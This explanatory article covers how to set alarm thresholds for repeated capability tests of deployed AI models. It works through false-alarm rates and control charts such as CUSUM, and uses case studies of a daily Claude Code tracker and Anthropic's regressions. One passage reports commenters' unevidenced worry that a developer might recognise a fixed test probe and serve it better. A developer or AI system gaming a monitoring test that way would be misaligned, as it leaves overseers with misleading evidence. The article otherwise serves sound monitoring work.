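# Setting alarm thresholds for repeated capability tests of deployed AI models

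## What an alarm on a repeated capability test has to decide

A capability probe is a fixed set of tasks that a tester runs repeatedly on a deployed AI model to measure one ability, such as finding flaws in software. Each round gives a score, usually the share of tasks the model solved. The tester compares this score with a baseline (an earlier score with its uncertainty) and raises an alarm when the gap passes some limit. That limit is hard to choose because scores vary even when nothing has changed, and a real change in the score need not mean a change in the ability.

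*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, on the same 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether a given whole number was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by a point or two, so it cannot explain changes this large.

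GPT-4's lower score in June did not necessarily mean it had become worse at recognising primes. The prompts told the models to reason step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, and the instruction raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it ignored the instruction, answered without reasoning and called nearly every number composite, which earns about 50% on a list that is half primes. GPT-3.5's gain also came partly from a change in how it answered. In March it tended to write "No" before reasoning, so it could reach the right conclusion and still be marked wrong. The June version reasoned first. Without the step-by-step instruction, its score rose by only about ten points, from 50.5% to 60.4%. An alarm on either model would have correctly signalled a change, but would not have shown what had changed.

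### Why testers go back to a released model

A developer normally freezes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that a test result holds for that frozen model until the next update, when testing has to start again. A model that kept learning from its users would have no frozen version for a result to apply to. Outsiders may not know when an update happens, because providers update models without changing their names (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

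The weights are also only part of what people use. The rest is a scaffold of tools, memory, instructions and retry loops that turns the model into a working system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), support for longer inputs, and new tools such as web search among the events that should prompt a new test. Some triggers are outside the developer's control, since anyone can publish a better scaffold for an unchanged model. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, can have a similar but smaller effect.

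The reasoning budget, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers, also matters. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured tendencies rather than abilities, but capability scores also apply only to the setting at which the model was tested.

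Elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's best performance, is therefore part of the measurement. OpenAI's safety policy, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treated the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what might emerge in real use. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies, whose testing timetables varied a good deal at the end of 2025. Microsoft had promised a preliminary screening at least every six months, Naver aimed to test quarterly, and Amazon tied retesting to major updates.

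Governments and private evaluators also test models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but it is less clear whether this work includes repeated testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' views from three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. One attendee said that third-party evaluations are often one-off events. Attendees also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but they did not agree on how often to test.

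### Four outcomes and two waiting times

Suppose a monthly probe has 200 tasks and the system has a 40% chance of solving each one, so it solves 80 in an average month. The smallest gain of concern, meaning the smallest rise the monitoring must catch, is five percentage points. An alarm after a rise of at least that size is a correct alarm, and an alarm without one is a false alarm. If such a rise occurs and the probe doesn't flag it within the time allowed, the result is a missed gain. If there is no such rise and no alarm, the result is correct silence.

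With the limit at 92 solved tasks, an unchanged system will reach it by luck in about 5% of months. A system that has improved to solving 45% of tasks will reach it in about 41% of months.

Those two percentages turn into waiting times. The average run length is the average number of rounds before an alarm, and it needs stating twice, once for no change and once for a given change. The formulas in *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, are short:

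- with no change, the average run length is 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm in one round;
- after a change, it is 1/(1 − β), where β is the chance that one round fails to flag the change.

Here that gives an average of 1/0.05, or 20 months, between false alarms and 1/0.41, or about 2.4 rounds, to flag the improved system. The detection delay is the time, or the number of test attempts, from the real change to the alarm. A change falls on average halfway between two monthly tests, so the first test comes half a month later and 2.4 rounds take about 1.9 months. Some gains take longer than average to detect. If the time allowed is three rounds, the chance of missing the gain is 0.59³, or about 20%.

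The example understates the false alarm rate because it treats the 40% as known exactly. A tester who estimated it from a single earlier round and kept the same margin of 12 tasks would have a false alarm rate nearer 12%. If that round happened to score low, the false alarms would recur, because the baseline stays low. The example also overstates the noise, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Scores vary less on a fixed set that contains some tasks the system nearly always solves and some it nearly never does. Measuring the noise is better than assuming it. Kaplan measures it with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

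### Forty-eight tests in a year

A 5% significance level is the usual standard for a single experiment. It means that one test of an unchanged system will raise a false alarm one time in twenty. Monitoring is never a single test. Four abilities tested every month for a year make 48 tests, and if the tests are independent and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^48 ≈ 0.91.

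So a tester who follows the textbook has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in the year, and should expect two or three. The 91% assumes that errors in the scores are independent, but four probes of one model share the same servers and software, and a fault there could push all four scores the same way. If all four always moved together, the year would hold only 12 separate chances of error. The chance of at least one false alarm would then drop to 46%, which is still high, and the false alarms would arrive four at a time.

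Factories have long faced this problem. They plot repeated measurements on control charts, with alarm limits conventionally set three standard deviations from the average, which produces about one false alarm per 370 points. More frequent measurements therefore produce more frequent false alarms. Thomas Bzik, writing for the standards body ASTM, describes a machine that takes a measurement every four minutes, or 360 a day, which results in nearly one false alarm a day. Statisticians also have corrections for multiple tests, which make each limit harder to cross as the number of tests grows.

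Strictness has a price. The table compares the limit of 92 tasks with one of 101, roughly three standard deviations above the baseline.

| | Alarm at 92 or more of 200 | Alarm at 101 or more of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm chance per round | 5% | 0.17% |
| Average rounds to a false alarm | 20 | about 590 |
| At least one false alarm in 48 independent tests | 91% | 8% |
| Average rounds to flag a rise from 40% to 50% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
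| Average rounds to flag a rise from 40% to 45% | 2.4 | 15 |
| Chance of missing a rise to 45% for three rounds | 20% | 81% |

The stricter limit nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches a ten-point rise in about two months. But it is close to useless for the five-point rise, which was the one that mattered, because on a monthly schedule the alarm would come more than a year late.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives a general rule in which the alarm goes off at the first round t when a statistic W_t, computed from all the scores so far, exceeds a limit b. Raising b makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, whatever the statistic. Using more tasks per round or choosing a better W_t improves this tradeoff. With 800 tasks, a three-standard-deviation limit would flag the five-point rise in a little over two rounds on average. The rule in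 the table could use a better W_t because it considers only the latest score, ignoring evidence such as five months of slightly high results.

Nobody can judge a claim of fast detection without knowing the detector's false alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes the comparison properly in its experiments on detecting when a model starts making things up. It tunes every detector to the same average run length on clean text before measuring the delays. At one false alarm per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), one of the detectors took about 12 tokens to fire.

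### Losses, gains and the cost of being wrong

Most public repeated tests are meant to detect losses of capability. Chen and colleagues, for instance, worried about software that breaks when the model underneath starts answering differently. Safety testers mostly look for gains, because they want to know whether a system has become able to do something dangerous. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so every figure above also applies to an equivalent test for losses.

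A false alarm about a loss of ability wastes an engineer's time and perhaps embarrasses a supplier, while a missed loss leaves customers with a worse product until somebody complains. For dangerous abilities, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) weighs the risk of missing a critical capability against the harm of an over-strict test, namely needless limits on a useful model and a loss of trust that may matter later, when the risk is real. False alarms can also create weeks of extra work. In the AI Security Institute's scheme, a worrying result from quick automated tests leads to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a worrying result there can lead to several weeks more.

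The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence when testers are looking for gains. They have to infer from failures that the system lacks an ability, whereas testers looking for losses start from an ability it has already shown. Failures can also result from a weak scaffold, a refusal, or the model ignoring an instruction, as GPT-4 did in June 2023. Even with a perfectly chosen alarm threshold, a test will miss a gain that its elicitation doesn't bring out.

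None of this points to one correct limit. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker says that three standard deviations is not a special number, and that the limit should depend on the costs of a false alarm and a bad part. Gekker and colleagues add that experts should agree on capability thresholds while they design the test, before there is a result to argue over. That seems right, if only because a developer with a launch date will find it easier to doubt a limit after the score has crossed it.

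### Three questions that one score can raise

An alarm can be set to go off whenever a new score differs from the baseline. That may be enough for a product that ought to stay the same. But if the developer keeps improving the system, the score will nearly always have changed, and an alarm that goes off at every release soon stops being useful.

Safety policies more often depend on whether the score has passed a set level. Developers choose that level by judging danger or readiness, regardless of last month's result. Magic, which builds coding models, chose 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark, as the score at which it would introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous, to leave time to act. Noise is most likely to cause a wrong result when the true success rate is close to the level.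 On the 200-task probe, a system with a true success rate of 47% will score 50% or more about one time in five.

The remaining question is whether the rate of progress has changed. Suppose the score on the same probe starts at 40% and climbs steadily by two points a month. After five months it is 50%, so the score has changed, but it has not passed a level of 60% and its rate of progress is the same. Now suppose the rate doubles to four points a month. To detect this, a tester has to compare the slopes before and after the change, and slopes are noisier than they look on a chart. With six monthly scores before the change and six after, the difference between the slopes is only about 1.7 times its standard error. That is too little for a confident alarm, even though the score has risen by 34 points by then.

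## A daily test of a coding agent, and what control charts would add

Marginlab, a company with no ties to the AI developers, runs a small but frequent public test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every day its tracker gives the agent 50 programming tasks and publishes the share solved. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company built the tracker after Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that faults had made its models worse for some users.

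The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems that can take a professional hours or days and often require changes across several files. GPT-5, the best model tested in the *SWE-Bench Pro* paper, solved 23.3% of them. Marginlab uses a hand-picked subset, newer models and Claude Code's own scaffold, so its much higher pass rates can be compared only with one another.

Marginlab runs the tasks through the ordinary Claude Code program, without a scaffold of its own. A fault anywhere between the user and the model can therefore lower the score. Customers would want the test to catch such faults, but the score alone isn't enough to locate them. The tracker also records running time, cost, and the number of tokens and tool calls, which may help locate the fault.

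Each day brings three comparisons with the baseline: one for the latest day, one for the past week and one for the past 30 days. Marginlab treats every run as a toss of the same weighted coin. If the chance of success is p, the standard deviation of a pass rate over n runs is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.58 and n = 50, the standard deviation is 7.0 percentage points. A change is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, or 13.7 points (Marginlab displayed 14.0), so the daily comparison can detect only very large drops. The tracker's maker conceded that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, and estimated that a day's runs would cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's per-token rates. Marginlab used a flat-rate subscription instead.

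### The alarm of January 2026

At the end of January, the tracker's baseline was 58% and the latest day's score was 50%. That eight-point fall was well within the daily limit, but the 655 runs of the past 30 days averaged about 54%, which Marginlab reported as a statistically significant degradation. A Hacker News thread about the report, copied on frontpage, drew hundreds of comments.

Whether the alarm was justified depends on how precisely Marginlab knew the 58% baseline. If the baseline was exact, the standard deviation of the average over 655 runs is 1.93 points and the limit is 3.8 points, so the fall of 4.1 points exceeds it. If the baseline was itself an average of 655 earlier runs, it has as much error as the new figure. The standard deviation of the difference is then √2 times larger, the limit rises to 5.3 points, and the fall doesn't exceed it. One commenter in the frontpage thread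 objected that a tester has to put the interval around the difference because both numbers are uncertain.

For a fall of 4.1 points to be significant, the baseline would have needed about 3,700 runs, or 74 days at 50 a day. That is the number of baseline runs, m, at which 1.96 × 49.4 × √(1/655 + 1/m) falls to 4.1, where 49.4 points is the standard deviation of a single run. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about two months old, and Marginlab's graph began on January 8. Several commenters asked why the graph started there and why the baseline was 58%. If the baseline came from the same few weeks, it was too short, and some of its runs could have been among those under test.

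Checking three windows adds to the problem, because on a day when nothing has changed, the chance that at least one of them shows a significant difference is about 13%. It would be 14% if the windows were independent, but they share data. Splitting the 5% significance level equally among the three would raise the 30-day limit from 3.8 to 4.6 points, even with a perfectly known baseline, and that alone would have prevented the January alarm. Because the test is repeated daily, even someone who looks only at the one-day figure has a 79% chance of seeing at least one significant change over a month in which the system hasn't changed.

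The January alarm may be stronger than this suggests, because the coin-toss formula overstates the noise on a fixed set of tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that Claude Code always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 12, and solves the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only those 18 tasks produce any noise, so the daily standard deviation falls from 7.0 points to 4.2. The limit with an estimated baseline then falls from 5.3 points to about 3.3, and the January alarm passes again. However, faults that hit many runs at once increase the noise. Ofir Press, a co-author of the older SWE-bench benchmark, pointed out in the thread that overloaded servers can move the score. Marginlab could have settled much of this by measuring the day-to-day variation in its own scores.

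Anthropic confirmed a fault. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the frontpage thread that a problem in the harness (the scaffold) had begun on January 26, that the team had removed it on January 28, and that Anthropic had since written tests to catch it. This doesn't prove that the alarm was right, because the dates don't fit the fall in the monthly average well. Those three days account for 150 of the month's 655 runs. If the other 505 had averaged 58%, the three days would have had to average about 40% to pull the whole month down to 54%. That is possible, but the one daily score that accompanied the alarm was 50%. The fault probably explains part of the fall, and chance or some earlier change explains the rest.

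### What the tracker showed later

By spring the tracker was following a newer model, Opus 4.6, with limits of ±13.8 points for a day, ±4.8 for a week of 350 runs and ±2.3 for a month of 1,400. The two longer limits look too tight. For any pass rate between 35% and 65%, the coin-toss formula gives at least 5.0 points for 350 runs and 2.5 for 1,400, and an uncertain baseline would widen both. A smaller noise estimate could justify tighter limits, but it should also have tightened the daily one.

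Even with these limits, the tracker seems to have missed a real change. Anthropic later disclosed that it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and restored it only on April 7. On April 6, after a month of daily tests had not flagged the change, StanAngeloff noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal" in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a Hacker News thread where users were complaining about declining quality. The lower setting may have made little difference on these 50 tasks, or the loss may have been smaller than the limits.

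A second tracker shows why the baseline needs to be reset when the model changes. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* uses a separate baseline for each model version: the median of its first 14 daily scores. The baseline was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. When the score later fell to 52%, it was 13 points below the newer baseline but only two below the older one, so a tester still using the older baseline would have seen almost no decline.

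Brown sells access to competing models and so benefits when customers want to switch. If each daily score rests on 50 runs, a 14-day median has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 3.1. The 11-point change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is much too large for this error to explain. The baselines for three versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were 58%, 54% and 56%, which are too close together to rank. The fall to 52% would be borderline significant if it lasted a single day, but overwhelming evidence of a decline if it lasted a whole week.

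### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, drew the first control chart in 1924. He later moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories and set out the method in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). He wanted to separate the variation that a stable process always has from variation with a particular cause that somebody could find and remove. For Marginlab's daily score, his method would go like this:

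1. Collect scores during a period when nothing is known to have changed, and take their average, μ₀.
2. Estimate the daily standard deviation, σ, from the scores themselves. For single daily values, the usual way is to average the absolute differences between neighbouring days and divide by 1.128.
3. Draw a lower limit at μ₀ − 3σ, and an upper one at μ₀ + 3σ if gains matter too.
4. Look for a cause whenever a score falls outside the limits.

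The second step would have replaced the coin-toss assumption with a measurement. Below, σ stays at the coin-toss value of 7.0 points (6.98 before rounding), which is the cautious choice if the tasks are the same every day.

With μ₀ = 58, the lower limit is about 37%. An unchanged system falls below it with a probability of 0.00135 a day, so the average run length with no change is 1/0.00135, or about 740 days. (The more familiar figure of 370 applies when both limits are used.) If the true pass rate drops to 54% and stays there, the four-point drop is 4/6.98 = 0.573 standard deviations, so the limit is 3 − 0.573 = 2.427 standard deviations below the new average. A score falls below it with a probability of 0.0076, and the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.0076, or about 130 days.

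That is more than four months, and Anthropic would probably have replaced the model by then. A Shewhart chart is this slow because it compares each score with the limits separately, without using earlier scores. Twenty scores of 52% in a row would be very unlikely for a system that averages 58%, yet each one is within the limits. Factories often add rules for long runs on one side of the average, but each extra rule makes false alarms more likely.

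Marginlab could also pay for more runs. Press recommended 300 tasks, with five or ten repetitions a day. Five repetitions would give 1,500 runs a day and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points. A three-sigma chart would then flag a four-point fall in about two days. At the prices above, this would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day, while switching to a better statistic would cost nothing.

### Two charts with a memory

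The gentler remedy is to average recent scores and give older ones less weight. S. W. Roberts proposed this in *Control Chart Tests Based on Geometric Moving Averages* (1959), and statisticians now call the result an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. The average on day t is

Z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)Z_{t−1},

where x_t is the day's score, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and Z starts at the baseline. With λ = 0.1, today's score counts for 10%, yesterday's for 9%, the one before for 8.1%, and so on. A larger λ gives the chart a shorter memory, and λ = 1 turns it back into a Shewhart chart.

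Averaging reduces the noise. The long-run standard deviation of Z is σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 1.6 points here. A lower limit 2.7 standard deviations of Z below the baseline, at 53.7%, gives roughly the same average of 740 days between false alarms. If the pass rate drops to 54%, Z drifts down towards 54%, and a small random dip then takes it below the limit. On average, the alarm comes roughly 24 days after the drop.

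E. S. Page had published a different solution five years earlier, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). His CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the shortfalls. For a fall in the score it is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (μ₀ − x_t) − k),

starting from zero, with an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is normally half the shift that the tester wants to catch, so two points here. Each day's contribution is then simply 56 minus the score. A day at 50% adds six points and a day at 60% takes four away. Five invented scores of 50, 60, 52, 48 and 54 would bring the sum to 6, 2, 6, 14 and 16.

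While the pass rate is 58%, the sum loses two points on an average day and keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good days would push the sum far below zero, and a later decline would take longer to raise it to h. After a drop to 54%, the sum gains two points on an average day and climbs until it crosses h. To detect an improvement, a tester runs a second sum with the sign of (μ₀ − x_t) reversed.

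It remains to choose h. David Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length of a CUSUM as

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²),

where Δ is the sum's average daily movement in units of σ, before the floor comes into play, and b is h/σ + 1.166. With no change, Δ is −2/6.98, or −0.287. Setting h at 50.9 points makes b equal to 8.46, and the formula gives (127.4 − 4.85 − 1)/0.164, which is about 740 days. After the drop Δ is +0.287, and with the same b the result is (0.008 + 4.85 − 1)/0.164, or 23.5 days. In practice the alarm comes at 52, since scores on 50 tasks move in steps of two points.

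The CUSUM therefore finds the four-point fall more than five times as fast as the Shewhart chart, using the same data and with the same interval between false alarms. Its advantage shrinks as the fall gets bigger:

| Lasting fall in the pass rate | Shewhart chart, average days to an alarm | CUSUM tuned to four points, average days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 740 |
| 2 points | 300 | 72 |
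| 4 points | 131 | 23.5 |
| 10 points | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The Shewhart chart detects a sudden collapse slightly faster than the CUSUM, so quality engineers often run both. If the daily noise were 4.2 points, as in the example with 18 uncertain tasks, a CUSUM retuned for that noise would flag the four-point fall in about 11 days.

The alarm would probably not have gone off in January. The 655 runs amount to about 13 full days, with an average of 53.9%, so each day would have added 2.1 points to the sum on average, or about 28 in all. The sum could have ended higher if the bad days came late, because the floor at zero would have limited how much earlier good days offset them. But unless the bad days were bunched together, it would still have been well short of the 51 needed for an alarm.

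### Why nothing beats the CUSUM on its own terms

The comparison above is for one example, so it leaves open whether some cleverer chart would do better still. Gary Lorden took up the question in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). He compared all detectors whose average run length with no change is at least some value γ, and judged each by its worst case: the longest average delay over every possible date of the change and every possible history before it. As γ grows, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

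ln(γ)/I,

where I is the average evidence that one observation gives for the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, I = δ²/2. Lorden proved that the CUSUM reaches this bound in the limit. Fifteen years later George Moustakides, in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986), proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, and not only for very large ones.

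Because the CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, extra protection against them adds little delay. Doubling Marginlab's interval from 740 days to 1,480 would lengthen the CUSUM's delay by only about four days, compared with more than 100 days for the Shewhart chart.

Daily tests of a coding agent don't meet all the conditions of these theorems. The tester has to know the score's distribution before and after the change, the observations have to be independent, and the change has to be sudden and permanent. The fault in January, for example, lasted only three days. If it had cut the score to 40%, it would have added 48 points to the sum before it ended, leaving the chart just short of an alarm.

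### What a wrong baseline does to the charts

Knowing the distribution before the change means knowing the baseline, and because the CUSUM is sensitive to small shifts, it is also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. Suppose Marginlab sets μ₀ at 58% from 655 runs. The standard error is 1.9 points, so a true rate of 56.1% would not be unusual. The sum would then have almost no tendency to fall back to zero, and false alarms would come every 76 days on average instead of every 740. The same error affects the Shewhart chart less, with false alarms every 310 days on average.

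An error in the other direction is harder to notice because it produces no false alarms or other signs of trouble. If the true rate was 59.9% and falls by four points to 55.9%, it is barely below the 56% at which the sum stops falling. The average delay before an alarm then grows from 23.5 days to 68.

Longer baselines help, but slowly. Even after 3,000 runs, or two months of testing, a baseline that is off by one standard error in the bad direction cuts the interval between false alarms to about 215 days. Few versions of Claude Code stay unchanged for that long. In 1987, Douglas Hawkins proposed a self-starting CUSUM, which needs no separate baseline period because it compares each new score with the average of all earlier ones. An early decline can lower that average and become harder to detect, so the method works best when the first few weeks are sound. If the old version is still available,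 a tester can replace the stored baseline with a paired comparison, running both versions on the same tasks. An e-process, a running measure of evidence that a tester may check at any time, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM controls only how often false alarms occur.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

So far the tasks have been the same every day. In practice a tester may replace some because their solutions have leaked, lose others to timeouts, or draw a new sample each week. If half the tasks in a probe are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 26% chance, the expected score is 58%. If the share of hard tasks rises to 60% one week, the expected score falls to 51.6%, although the agent is exactly as good as before. A CUSUM would accumulate this drop like any other decline.

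Surgeons have the same problem, since a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) dealt with it by scoring each operation against the patient's risk. They used records of earlier heart operations to estimate each patient's chance of dying. After each new operation, they added its score to a running sum, and a death counted for more if the patient had been likely to survive.

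The method carries over directly to coding tasks. Let p be the chance that the unchanged agent solves a particular task, and let R be the factor by which the odds of success would fall. A drop from 58% to 54% corresponds to an R of about 0.85. Each run then contributes

- ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)] if the agent solves the task;
- ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)] if it fails.

As before, the sum can't go below zero. Failing an easy task (p = 0.95) adds 0.154 to the sum, and passing it subtracts 0.009. Failing a hard task (p = 0.10) adds only 0.015, and passing it subtracts 0.147. A week with more hard tasks brings more failures, but each adds little, so the sum doesn't drift.

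The adjustment is only as accurate as the values of p. Thirteen days of testing give 13 runs of each task, and a success rate from 13 runs can have a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. Grouping similar tasks helps, as does keeping the task set unchanged, which is the simplest argument for Marginlab's fixed set of 50.

### When people respond to the system under test

Hospitals that monitor prediction algorithms have run into a problem that adjusting for difficulty can't solve. Suppose an algorithm correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication. Doctors treat half of them with a drug that halves the risk, so 30 patients have the complication instead of 40. The algorithm now appears to overstate the risk by ten percentage points, but only because the doctors acted on its prediction.

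Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*. They showed that the obvious solution, monitoring only untreated patients, can produce too many false alarms, because the algorithm rated most of these patients as low-risk and because who goes untreated changes as doctors' trust in the algorithm changes. Monitoring can still be valid if it compares patients with similar characteristics, and if either those characteristics account for who got treated or the remaining bias stays constant over time. They used this to build a CUSUM chart whose limits adapt as data arrive. In their simulations, too much trust in the algorithm delayed detection of a real decline.

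Users of coding agents react similarly. StanAngeloff described continually adding standing instructions to keep Claude Code on track, and another user in the thread avoided trouble by breaking work into small, narrow pieces. Such workarounds could have hidden part of a decline if Anthropic had judged quality only by how often users' tasks succeeded. Users who took their hardest tasks elsewhere would have hidden more of it.

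A fixed probe avoids this feedback because its tasks stay the same whatever users do, but the developer might recognise it. Commenters in both threads worried that Anthropic could spot the same 50 tasks arriving every day and give them better service. They had no evidence of this, and the January alarm counts somewhat against it. Spreading the runs over several ordinary accounts would make the probe harder to recognise. It would also average out any experiments in which Anthropic gives different users different versions, which a tracker on one account could mistake for a change in the whole product.

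## Three Claude Code regressions that internal tests missed

Anthropic can test Claude Code far more thoroughly than an outside tracker with 50 tasks a day, but in the spring of 2026 its own tests did little better at catching regressions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), three separate changes had made the product worse for some users, and the last stayed in place until April 20. All three were changes to the scaffold or its settings, not to a model's weights.

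The first regression began on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen. Marginlab's tracker had not flagged this change. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, and Anthropic accepted that loss. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users stayed on the default even after Anthropic added notices about changing it, and the company went back to high in April. The mistake was in judging how large a loss matters, so a better significance test would not have prevented it.

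On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

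The bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had gone stale, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested an external build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

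The third change, made on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no loss on the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

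Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's tests had also missed regressions the summer before, although those came from faults in the servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers on and off in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A pass-or-fail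 score doesn't record mistakes that the model corrects before the end. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12 that it had found the causes.

### How likely a test is to notice a 3% loss

Several weeks of clean results on the system prompt are reassuring only if the tests had a good chance of detecting a 3% loss. A test's statistical power is the probability that it flags a real change of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The monthly probe of 200 tasks in the first section, with its limit at 92, had a power of 41% against a five-point rise. A test with 20% power against a given loss would miss it four times out of five, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the loss didn't happen.

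Anthropic does not report how many tasks its evaluations included, or whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. The calculations below treat it as three percentage points. Adding tasks would raise the statistical power of the tests, but it costs money. A cheaper way to raise it is to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare them task by task, which reduces noise.

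### Counting the tasks that flip

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, worked out such a paired comparison at Amazon for engineers who make a model cheaper to run and want to know whether they have damaged it. It suits a change of system prompt equally well. Suppose that the old version solves 232 of 400 tasks (58%) and the new one 220 (55%). A two-by-two table shows where the two versions agree:

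| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 206 | 26 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 154 |

On 360 tasks both versions pass or both fail, so these tasks contain no evidence about which version is better. The other 40 tasks flip. If b is the number of tasks lost and c the number gained, out of N in all, then

- the flip rate is (b + c)/N, here 40/400, or 10%;
- the fall in the score is (b − c)/N, here 12/400, or three points.

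If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of at least b heads is

p = Σ C(b + c, k)/2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 26 or more heads in 40 tosses this gives 4.0%, so at the 5% level the tester should raise an alarm. Someone who compared only the two averages, as if they came from separate sets of tasks, would get about 20% and see nothing unusual.

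The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published the idea in 1947, with an approximate formula that treats gains and losses alike. Kübler and colleagues use the exact coin-toss probabilities and count only losses as evidence of a regression, so their version is called the exact one-sided McNemar test.

### How many tasks a three-point change needs

For a paired test, the number of tasks needed is approximately

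N = (z_α + z_β)² × f/δ²,

where f is the flip rate and δ the change to detect. For a one-sided test at 5% significance and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, which makes the squared term 6.18. With a flip rate of 10% and a change of three points, N is 6.18 × 0.10/0.0009, or about 690 tasks.

Without pairing, the sum of the two scores' variances, 2p(1 − p), replaces f. At 50% accuracy this sum is 0.5, five times f, and the tester needs about 3,400 tasks per version. A two-sided test, which checks for both gains and losses, needs about 870 tasks with pairing or 4,400 per version without it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gets 969 tasks for a three-point difference, using a two-sided paired test with slightly more variance.

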